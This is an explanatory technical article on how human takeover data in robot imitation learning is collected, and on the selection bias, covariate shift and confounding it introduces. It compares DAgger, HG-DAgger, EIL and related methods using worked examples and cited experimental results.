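# Selection bias and distribution shift in training data from human takeovers

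## How takeover data is collected and what can bias it

Takeover data is recorded while a person supervises a machine that is still learning a task. The machine, usually a robot arm or a simulated car, acts by itself. When something looks wrong, the person takes the controls, fixes the problem and gives the controls back. Engineers then use the recording to train the machine further. These recordings are useful partly because they contain mistakes and their repair, which ordinary demonstrations mostly lack. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found a recovery from an error in only 3.68% of the episodes.

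Corrections appear only where a person chose to take over, so the data overrepresents bad moments. It also never shows what the machine would have done next without the takeover.

The overseer is the person who watches and can take control, and the agent is the learning machine. A takeover is a stretch of time in which the overseer's actions replace the agent's. An untouched step is a step where the overseer could have taken over but did not.

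### One episode and its log

An episode is one attempt at a task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives an example of a supervised episode. A robot reaches for a mug and misses. The overseer takes control with a hand-held device and corrects the motion, then the agent resumes and completes the task.

An episode is a sequence of short steps, often 20 or more per second. On each step, the cameras and joint sensors deliver a reading, the agent computes an action, and the motors execute it unless the overseer has control. The switch that transfers control can be simple. In RaC, the overseer holds down a side button on a virtual-reality controller to move the robot arm with their hand, and releases it to return control to the agent. The robot system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses a foot pedal instead, and the pedal's position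 also sets the takeover label, 0 or 1, for every step.

*Res-HIL* (2026), on training a robot for dexterous manipulation, gives an unusually explicit rule for when the overseer should take over. The overseer steps in when the robot's current motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot cannot recover from, and lets go once the robot is back in a recoverable state. The overseer must still judge whether such an outcome is likely.

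Hu and colleagues split the takeover into a recovery, in which the overseer moves the robot back to a familiar position, and then a correction, in which the overseer completes the part of the task that had gone wrong. They had to make this sequence a rule because the data they collected without it consisted mostly of corrections. So the data depends on the overseer's instructions as well as their judgment.

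A log of the mug episode might look like this:

| What happens | Agent's proposed action | Action the robot executes | Takeover flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches and misses | close gripper | close gripper | 0 |
| The overseer backs the arm away | keep closing | open and retreat | 1 |
| The overseer lines up and grasps | move left | move right, then close | 1 |
| The agent carries on | lift | lift | 0 |

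Gao and colleagues recommend keeping all of this, along with the reason for the takeover and the final outcome. They also insist that an episode with a takeover counts as assisted, even if the agent performs the last stretch alone. The column of proposed actions is easy to leave out, but it is needed to tell what the agent was about to do when the overseer stepped in. It doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had taken that action.

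*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) reports 134 attempts at a robot station that assembles sandwiches, with 362,000 frames and 333 takeovers, about two and a half per attempt. Each unbroken run of flagged frames counts as one takeover. The flag starts when the overseer reacts, some time after the mistake began.

Training sets often contain much less than could be logged. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes a human-in-the-loop mode in the robot-learning library LeRobot that saves only the human corrections by default; the user has to switch on recording of the agent's own frames. Hu and colleagues keep the whole episode if the agent completed it without a takeover, and otherwise keep only the human's steps. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, keep takeovers only from successful attempts. These choices are reasonable for collecting good examples to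 copy, but they add a second filter to the overseer's choice of when to step in. If a data set leaves out the steps where the overseer did not intervene, we cannot calculate how often the overseer stepped in at a given spot, because the total number of visits is missing.

Other systems keep all the data but give parts of it unequal weight. HIL-SERL, the robot-training system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps two stores of data. The agent's steps go into one store, the overseer's steps go into both, and half of every training batch comes from each. *Res-HIL* likewise draws half of each batch from a store of demonstrations and takeovers, so that the agent's steps do not swamp the rare human corrections. When takeovers are rare, they therefore make up a much larger share of the training samples than of the steps collected.

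### States, actions, returns and values

The vocabulary for what the machine learns comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

A state, $s$, is the situation at one step as the learner represents it, for example the camera images and the robot's joint positions. An action, $a$, is what the robot does on that step. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent and the overseer each have a policy, although nobody has written down the overseer's.

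A reward, $r$, is a number that scores a step. In HIL-SERL a trained classifier looks at the camera images and awards 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The return adds up the rewards from one step onwards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is at or slightly below 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

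The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state if policy $\pi$ chooses all the actions from there on. The Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Q-values are useful because they rank the actions open to the agent. Nobody knows them exactly, so a learning system trains a function, called the critic, to estimate them.

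The superscript $\pi$ means that a state's value depends on who acts next, and much of the difficulty with takeover data comes from this dependence. A state in which a mug is sliding towards the edge of a table has a low value if the agent must cope alone, and a high one if a competent overseer is ready to take over. Both values are correct because they assume different policies.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest alternative to methods that learn values, uses supervised learning to copy the recorded action in each state. It needs only pairs of states and actions, not rewards or a critic.

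### The gating function and the mixture policy

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe the overseer with two functions, one for when they act and one for how. The "when" is the gating function, $g$: the probability that the overseer takes over, given the current state or the recent history. The "how" is the overseer's policy. Together with the agent's policy they determine the actions that end up in the log. If $g$ depends only on the current state,

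$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = g(s)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) + (1 - g(s))\,\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s).$$

When a log combines the overseer's and the agent's actions, the combined behavior is called the mixture policy. Suppose a car approaches a junction where the overseer would always brake and the agent would brake 20% of the time, and each has control on half of the approaches. The log then records braking on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of approaches, which is not the braking rate of either driver.

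The formula assumes that the overseer's decision does not depend on the action the agent has just chosen. That assumption fails in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), where the overseer sees the agent's proposed action and then either allows it or takes control. If the overseer at the junction takes over whenever the agent fails to brake, which happens on 80% of approaches, the formula with $g = 0.8$ gives 84% braking, but every car actually brakes. The steps where the overseer does not take over are also misleading, because the agent brakes in all of them but chooses to brake on only one in five approaches overall.

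The gating function $g$ also changes during training and differs from person to person. HIL-SERL's overseers step in often at the beginning and less as the agent improves, so one log combines data from many versions of the agent, collected at different takeover rates. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. Estimating $g$ from such data requires comparing takeovers with steps where no one intervened.

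### Who decides when control changes hands

In human-gated collection, the overseer watches continuously and decides when to step in. HG-DAgger is the standard human-gated method. In robot-gated collection, software computes a score at each step and calls the overseer when the score crosses a limit. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which introduced a robot-gated method, compared the two approaches in a user study. In the human-gated condition, participants monitored several robots continuously and chose when to help. In the robot-gated condition, they played the card-matching game Concentration until a robot requested help.

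Robot gating saves human attention, but it needs a good score for deciding when to ask for help. A common choice is uncertainty, which engineers measure by training several copies of the policy and checking how far their actions disagree. Cai and colleagues show two simulated drives where this score fails. It missed a car ahead that swerved suddenly, when the overseer wanted to step in, and it triggered a request for help on a curve that the overseer thought the agent could manage. These two drives illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Cai and colleagues instead collect some human-gated episodes first and train the software to predict when a human would take over. That gate will presumably reproduce the habits of those first overseers.

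Tang and Zhi automate the return of control too. Their software compares the robot's observations and planned actions with a memory of successful attempts. It passes control to the overseer after several poor matches in a row and returns it to the robot after several good ones in a row.

Robot gating makes the data easier to correct afterwards because the takeover rule is in the code, so researchers can recompute it for every step instead of guessing at a person's reasons. The takeovers are still not a fair sample of the agent's behaviour, because they come from situations where the score was bad. A strict cut-off also means that the log contains only the overseer's actions in some situations and only the agent's in others.

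In a third design, neither the human nor the agent chooses when a takeover begins. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first lets the agent fail in simulation without interference. An annotator marks the interval in which the failure must have begun, and the simulator restores ten randomly chosen moments from that interval for a human to take over. The log includes all 2,823 attempts, of which 2,400 were accepted as recoveries and the operator abandoned about 300. Because the failed run exists before any takeover, this is one of the few designs that show what the agent did without help. It requires restoring a past state exactly, which is possible in a simulator but not in a physical setting such as a kitchen. The data are still selected, because one person did all the annotating and operating and every takeover comes from a failed run.

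Some systems have no gate. *BlenDAgger* (2026) combines the human's correction with the agent's action on the same step, so the step can't be attributed to only one of them.

### Covariate shift, selection bias and confounding

Covariate shift is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the agent meets when it acts alone. Takeovers cause it by steering the robot away from states the agent would have reached and into states it would not. Hu and colleagues therefore end an episode as soon as the takeover is over, because anything later would start from a situation the human had helped to create. In a simulated assembly task, performance improved faster with added data under this rule than when episodes continued after the takeover. For shared driving, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) derives an upper limit on the gap between the states under mixed control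 and those under the agent alone, and the limit tightens as takeovers become rarer. But even when the average gap is small, the states that make it up can be the dangerous ones.

Selection bias is distortion that arises when the chance of a takeover being recorded depends on what is being estimated. Overseers step in where the agent seems about to fail, so neither the takeovers nor the untouched steps are a fair sample of how the agent performs. Overseers can also misjudge when they need to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced participant who had stepped in said afterwards that the robot looked as if it would have recovered by itself, given more patience. The log of that run therefore records a takeover at a point where the robot might have corrected itself.

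Confounding is distortion that arises when something the learner can't observe affects both the overseer's behaviour and the outcome. For instance, an overseer standing beside the robot may hear the gripper slipping and take over in a scene that looks normal to the cameras.

### A robot on a path

We can quantify these distortions with a small invented example. A robot walks along a raised path, either in the centre or at the edge. Out of 1,000 steps, it spends 900 in the centre and 100 at the edge.

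The overseer takes over on 1% of the centre steps and 90% of the edge steps, so $g(\text{centre}) = 0.01$ and $g(\text{edge}) = 0.9$. Takeovers are random given the position, with every edge step equally likely to lead to one. The learner can see the position too, so there is no confounding in this version of the case.

If no human takes over at the edge, the robot reaches its goal 20% of the time and otherwise falls. After a takeover, it always reaches the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling gives 0, with no discount, so the value of a position is the probability of reaching the goal from there.

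## Why small imitation errors grow, and why a human is put on watch

Suppose the robot on the raised path learns by copying a person who steers it well. The person keeps it near the centre, so the recording has almost no steps at the edge and no example of getting back. A small error then puts the robot where it is likely to make more. This is largely why engineers put humans on watch during training.

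Below, the expert is the person or program that supplies the correct actions. An overseer is one kind of expert.

### How one mistake leads to many

In an episode of $T$ steps, the agent makes a mistake whenever its action differs from the expert's choice in the same state. After behavioural cloning, the agent makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. Recordings of the expert can't provide an error rate for any other states.

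Now the agent acts alone, and each step costs something between 0 and 1. The extra cost builds up like this:

1. Until its first mistake, the agent takes the same actions as the expert. It therefore meets the same states, and the measured error rates apply.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is at most the error rate at that step. Over the whole episode, these error rates add up to $T\varepsilon$.
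3. After the first mistake, the agent may be in a state that the expert never visited. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, which comes to at most $T$.

Writing $J$ for the expected total cost of an episode, this gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{agent}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + T\varepsilon \times T = J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 100 extra mistakes, or one on every step. That is too pessimistic, since even an agent that has a 1% chance of going wrong on each step and never recovers makes only about 37 mistakes on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an exact formula for a sequence-prediction task in which each wrong prediction becomes the next input, and the result there is about 29. If mistakes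 didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how small errors grow when a policy is cloned from human driving. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the policy learns to predict the next action from the last one. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it was just braking.

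### Labels for the states the agent reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that collects training data where the agent goes wrong. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the recording. Then the agent acts, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken. In the simplest version, the agent still carries out its own action. The agent then retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

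To see why this helps, imagine that the agent acts for the first $t$ steps of an episode and the expert does the rest. Compare this with an episode in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The only difference is who chooses the action at step $t$. If both would choose the same action, the cost is the same. If they disagree, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, the cost rises by at most some amount $u$. Making this comparison once for every step leads from an episode run entirely by the expert to one run entirely by the agent, so

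$$J(\pi_{\text{agent}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

With $u = 1$, the bound for the same values of $T$ and $\varepsilon$ is 1 instead of 100. The $T^2$ factor disappears because $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states the agent itself visits, so the bound no longer depends on a worst-case assumption about unfamiliar states.

The number $u$ is the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert handles everything afterwards. Researchers call a task recoverable when $u$ is small. A car drifting towards a lane marking is recoverable because a good driver can straighten it within a few steps. A robot that has stepped off the path is not recoverable, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again 100.

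The comparison between 100 and 1 also assumes that the agent can reach the same $\varepsilon$ in both cases. That may be optimistic, because a DAgger agent has to learn the right action both in the expert's states and in the states its own errors lead to. The proof also requires roughly $T$ or more rounds of data collection and a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally lack.

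The experiments were still encouraging. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated laps on a track with a drop on both sides. More demonstration laps did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The training data therefore didn't show Mario right up against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck there at first, but the planner labelled those states and later policies learned to get free.

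### When cloning is better, or worse, than εT²

Later work found that cloning often does much better than the worst case. A lot depends on whether the agent's policy could match the expert exactly, given enough data. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit the agent's states? | Extra cost of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
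| Easy | Yes | Not required | Goes to 0 with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | At most $CuT\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon T^2$, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to $\varepsilon T^2$ |

Here $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and how often the expert does. If the robot spends 10% of its steps at the edge of the path and the demonstrator spent 2% there, $C$ is 5. With $u = 1$, the bound on the extra cost is also 5. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a good simulator can replace a live expert in the Goldilocks regime. Engineers run the agent in the simulator to see which states it visits, then give more weight to demonstrations from those states.

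Many standard test tasks are easy for cloning. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 4,605 on a simulated running task where the expert scored 4,487. It also came close to the expert on most of the other six tasks. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method has fixed compounding errors.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can avoid the $T^2$ factor in a broad class of problems. The policy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. The proof uses $p$, the chance that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, instead of the error rate per step. A departure adds at most $T$ to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most $Tp$. With $p = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, that is 1. $p$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations,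 however long each one is. The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound is still correct, but it assumes an error rate per step, and a 1% error rate per step is much worse than a 1% error rate per episode.

Foster and colleagues also prove that live access to the expert can't improve on this in general, even when $u = 1$. The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the policy class includes the expert's policy, and that all steps share one set of parameters. The first two assumptions are unlikely to hold for a human driver. If the expert's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of $T$, although live labels don't remove that worst case either. If the policy can't represent the expert, the per-step error can again be multiplied by the length of the episode.

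A live expert can also reduce the data needed when mistakes are easier to repair than to avoid. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to repair on the second step. Cloning needs many demonstrations because it has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the repair.

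The comparison also depends on how researchers count effort. Foster and colleagues count whole labelled episodes, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. Their algorithm runs the agent, picks one state at random from the episode and asks the expert to label only that state. Their bounds favour live labels when $c$, the cost of a live label relative to a recorded one, is much smaller than $R/u$, where $R$ is the most reward an episode can bring. If $R = 100$, then $R/u$ is 100 when $u = 1$, which leaves plenty of room for expensive labels, but only 2 when $u = 50$, which leaves hardly any. In simulated walking and running, with trained networks as the experts, the live method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

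Li and Zhang also give a reason to combine demonstrations with live labels. In their example, an agent drives along a cliff edge, where any mistake is fatal, and sometimes moves onto a safe slope, where a mistake leaves it stuck in a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. An agent trained only on live labels keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much. Combining demonstrations of the cliff with a few live labels in the rest area solves the task. This resembles the usual practice of starting from demonstrations and adding takeovers, but the theory doesn't cover takeovers directly. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of human control may take less effort than labelling each of its states, and leave this to future work.

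The favourable theorems assume that the agent usually chooses exactly the expert's action. That is reasonable for a button press, but a robot's steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with such continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, one millimetre would become about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

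Small imitation errors can grow even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

There are ways around this result. Simchowitz and colleagues got better results from diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and better still when the policy committed to several actions at a time. They also proved that cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with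 episode length on a simulated walker with continuous actions, so the worst case isn't typical. Because it is still possible, though, demonstrations alone can't guarantee safety on a new machine.

### Why the human needs the controls

In DAgger, the expert has to say what they would do while something else is driving. A planning program can do this without difficulty, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people find it hard. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, feels the car respond and adjusts. In the simplest version of DAgger, the car never responds to the driver's action, because it is only recorded as a label.

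In one version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the expert's or the agent's action goes to the motors. The car then responds to some of the driver's actions and not to others, which feels like a delay in the steering. People tend to overcorrect for a delay, so their labels drift away from how they would normally drive. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia et al., 2026) points out that people are also poor at specifying commands for several joints of a robot arm at once, and can't do it at all at the speed of the control loop.

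HG-DAgger instead lets the expert decide when to drive. The agent starts with a cloned policy and drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. The method adds only the expert's actions during takeovers to the original demonstrations. In the notation of the previous section, the gating function $g$ is 1 in states the expert considers unsafe and 0 elsewhere.

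Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart, which the agent had to weave between. All methods began with a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, then trained for five more rounds with about 2,000 new labels in each. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies left the road less often, hit fewer cars and improved more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay had spoiled the labels, but they didn't measure label quality. Their settings make the explanation plausible. By the fifth round the expert had control on about 44% of steps, chosen at random, so control switched between the expert and the agent on roughly every second step.

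They also drove a real test car among simulated obstacles:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from only five obstacle layouts, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be due to chance. HG-DAgger's steering distribution was also 21% closer to the human data than DAgger's.

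Kelly and colleagues used the moments of takeover to identify risky states. Each time the expert stepped in, they recorded the policy's uncertainty, again measured by disagreement between copies. They averaged the most recent quarter of these values to get a warning level. In simulated drives, the agent had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states with uncertainty above that level as when it started below it.

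### The price of letting people drive

Kelly and colleagues don't prove a guarantee for HG-DAgger, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over unchanged because the states now come from the mixture policy. DAgger permits some expert control while collecting data, but its proof requires the expert's average share of the steps to fall towards zero over the rounds. Even a small share has a large effect on long episodes. If the expert acts on a random 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one expert action.

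Some expert control can still be useful early on. In the Mario experiment, Ross and colleagues got slightly better results when they halved the expert's share of control each round than when they gave the agent full control from the second round. They suggest that the expert freed Mario from places where he would have stayed stuck, which made the data more varied. When they reduced the expert's share by only a tenth each round, the agent learned much more slowly.

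With a human gate, nobody sets the expert's share in advance. It may fall as the agent improves, as it did in the last round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, but it isn't guaranteed to reach zero. As a rough illustration, suppose the overseer takes over at some point in 10% of episodes. Until the first takeover, an episode goes as it would have without an overseer, so the probability of any set of states differs by at most 10 percentage points between the mixture policy and the agent alone. An agent with a 1% error rate on the mixture's states could therefore have an error rate as high as 11% on its own. With $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the bound on the extra cost rises from 1 to 11.

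Even the 1% error rate is hard to measure from takeover data. DAgger's expert labels every state the agent visits, including those where the agent is doing fine. HG-DAgger has no labels for steps where the overseer didn't take over, so its data can't show how often the overseer let small mistakes pass. Training on recoveries alone causes other problems, which keeping the original demonstrations helps avoid.

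Long takeovers make the mismatch worse. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, argue that a person who keeps control for a long stretch gives better labels but may move the robot far from anywhere its own policy would go. Most of the takeover then teaches the agent about the expert's route rather than its own errors. To correct this, they generate extra training examples around each recorded takeover. They estimate how far the policy tends to stray, shift the recorded states by about that much, and add actions that lead back to the expert's path.

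Wang and Kantor tested the idea on simulated robot arms in cluttered spaces. On a flat, three-joint arm, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. HG-DAgger reached 87.3% after five rounds, and the extra examples raised that to 89.3%. On a more realistic task, in which the arm had to reach an engine lever, two rounds of HG-DAgger did not clearly improve on cloning's 58.0%. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little opportunity for a useful takeover. With the extra examples, success was 68.8% after the first round and 63.4% after the second, though results varied considerably between runs.

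The gains are consistent with the argument that takeovers cover too few of the states the agent itself reaches, but they don't establish it. Wang and Kantor didn't compare takeovers of different lengths, and on the flat arm a well-chosen fixed amount of noise worked just as well. The expert was also a path planner that returned control after a fraction of its planned route, whereas a person might keep control for longer.

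Researchers who train language-model agents face a similar choice about how long the expert should stay in control. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) finds that such agents move further from the expert's states as a task goes on. In its method, the student model begins a programming task and a stronger model finishes it, so the early states are the student's own, but the expert controls every turn after the switch. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) instead mixes student and teacher turn by turn and trains the student on the teacher's labels. This improved programming agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks held out from training. The main reason for human gating is that people label badly when they aren't driving, which doesn't apply to a teacher model because it can label any turn without having been in control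 beforehand.

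## How sampling near failures changes the policy that is imitated

An overseer who steps in mostly near failures also chooses which states the agent learns from. Let $d(s)$ be the share of all steps that the robot spends in state $s$. If the overseer takes over there with probability $g(s)$, the share of takeovers that come from $s$ is

$$d(s \mid \text{takeover}) = \frac{g(s)\,d(s)}{\sum_{s'} g(s')\,d(s')}.$$

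The denominator, the overall takeover rate, is the same for every state, so a state's share of the takeovers is proportional to $g(s)$ times how often the robot visits that state.

On the raised path, the overseer takes over on 1% of the 900 centre steps and 90% of the 100 edge steps, which gives 9 takeovers in the centre and 90 at the edge. The edge therefore makes up 10% of all steps but 91% of takeovers. The 901 steps without a takeover overrepresent the centre, with 891 there and 10 at the edge.

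This skew doesn't change which action is correct in each position. Given enough data, a policy that can treat the two positions separately would learn the same actions from takeovers as from labels on every step. But nine examples from the centre may not be enough, and a neural network trained mostly on examples from the edge tends to apply what it learned there to similar-looking states.

The extreme case is a network that can't tell the two positions apart. Suppose the correct steering angle is 0° in the centre and 10° at the edge. A network that minimises the squared error outputs the average of its training labels, which is 1° with labels for every step and 9.1° with takeovers alone, so the robot trained only on takeovers swerves even when it is walking safely down the middle.

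Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, saw policies get worse in this way on a real robot arm. One policy was trained to flip books upright on a shelf and the other to stretch a belt over two pulleys. After training on 150 demonstrations each, they succeeded in 40% and 20% of attempts. Xu and colleagues then collected 50 episodes with corrections and continued training on those alone. Success fell to about 10% and 5%, averaged over three ways of collecting corrections, including ordinary takeovers. The arm moved unsteadily and soon reached unfamiliar states, probably because the corrections covered such different situations from the original data. Retraining from scratch on the demonstrations and corrections together avoided this drop but barely improved on the original policies.

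The best results came from a small second policy that adjusted the original policy's actions. Its training data included steps where nobody intervened, labelled as needing no adjustment. Without these steps, it could have extrapolated badly to parts of the task that nobody had corrected. Success rose to 100% on the books and 70% on the belt, but this policy also used a force sensor, which accounted for much of the gain.

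### Copying the rescue but not avoiding the danger

An agent can copy every takeover perfectly and still need the overseer just as often. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, proved this while developing a method of the same name, EIL. They separate two losses:

- The first measures how often the agent leaves the region that the overseer considers good enough, over the states the agent reaches by itself.
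- The second measures how often the agent's choice differs from the overseer's action during takeovers.

A learner trained only on takeovers minimises only the second loss. Spencer and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of its policies comes close to the lowest copying loss that any single policy could have achieved over all the rounds. The first loss has no such limit, because training never penalises the agent for getting into trouble.

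The counterexample has only two decisions. At the start, the agent can go right, which is fine, or left, which leads to a bad state. In the bad state, the overseer always takes over and goes left again to get out. Each bad state or wrongly copied action adds one point to the losses below.

| Choice at the start | Choice in the bad state | Loss for bad states | Loss for copying takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
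| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the first row copies the overseer perfectly, but it enters the bad state in every episode. The policies that start by going right also have a copying loss of zero, because they never trigger a takeover. Minimizing the copying loss therefore doesn't favor them over the first policy. More takeovers don't help, since each one shows the same escape from the same bad state.

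The counterexample proves that this failure is possible, not that it is common. A learner might choose correctly by luck. Training also tends to start from full demonstrations, and in this example an expert would go right at the start. HG-DAgger, as Kelly and colleagues designed it, keeps those demonstrations, which would prevent the failure here. Demonstrations help less when the agent's own errors have taken it to a state the expert never visited, and its next mistake there leads to a takeover.

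EIL adds the missing loss by also learning from the agent's own steps. It treats the last few steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good enough, using a threshold on a learned score.

Spencer and colleagues compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale car learning to take a sharp right turn. Every method started from the same very poor settings and one full example drive, and the human stepped in to prevent collisions and jerky steering. Jerkiness here means the sum of the absolute changes in steering angle.

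| Driver | Expert steps until collisions stopped | All steps until collisions stopped | Jerkiness after training | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions and needed less expert driving than EIL, but its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human's. EIL's steering was about 18% jerkier than the human's. Spencer and colleagues explain that the takeovers consisted largely of sudden recovery manoeuvres, which the car then reproduced in ordinary driving. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the human chose not to intervene.

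This explanation fits the steering example on the path, but the experiment covers one corner and one small car. The difference between 223 and 311 expert steps could easily be luck. Smooth steering isn't enough by itself, since the cloned policy was the smoothest and never stopped crashing.

### Are takeover actions good demonstrations?

So far we have assumed that the overseer's actions are correct. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption on the 24 runs their eight participants supervised. For each task, they used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy and its Q-values.

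The only reward came at the goal, so a Q-value can be read as a count of steps. If an action leads to the goal in $n$ steps, its value is roughly proportional to $\gamma^n$, and a logarithm recovers $n$. Teegavarapu and colleagues score an action $a$ by comparing its time to the goal with that of the best action, $a^*$, in the same state:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}.$$

The reference policy scores 1 by construction. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and takeover actions averaged 3.16. If the best action would reach the goal in 20 steps, an action with a score of 3.16 would reach it in about 63.

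A single poor action is unlikely to do that much harm. The measure assumes that the reference policy acts from the next step on, and that policy could usually undo a small wrong movement quickly. Some of the high scores may come from dropped objects, or from states very near the goal, where a few wasted steps multiply the ratio. The learned Q-values may also be too low for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The gap between takeovers and demonstrations is more informative than either number alone, though it may be partly due to takeovers starting from awkward positions.

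Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored each takeover as a whole, dividing the reduction in the robot's distance to the goal, measured in steps, by the takeover's length. A 20-step takeover that starts 60 steps from the goal and ends 50 steps from it scores 0.5. If it ends 65 steps away, it scores −0.25. They found that 83.0% of takeovers scored below 1, the pace of a near-expert, and 30.1% scored below 0, leaving the robot further from the goal than before.

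Takeovers with negative progress can be useful training data, so a filter that discarded all of them would lose valuable recoveries. Under the recover-then-correct rule of Hu and colleagues, overseers back the robot up on purpose, and policies trained on this data did better than those trained on ordinary corrections. Backing up is often easier to learn than the precise movement that failed, because the robot can retry from many positions. It also lets the robot try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, the probability of failing three in a row is 6.4%.

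More worryingly, the human's action was often no better than the robot's. According to the reference Q-values, the human chose the better action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The lowest figure is barely better than chance. A takeover as a whole can still help when its individual actions look poor, but copying those actions one by one is then a weak way to learn from it.

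Some of the poor actions come from the handover itself. *ROVE* (2026) describes this on a humanoid robot, whose operator had to match their own body and hands to the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled the robot's hand back or spent time adjusting. A policy that learned from all the takeover actions also tended to hesitate, and it did worse than one trained only on demonstrations at putting bread in a toaster and erasing a whiteboard.

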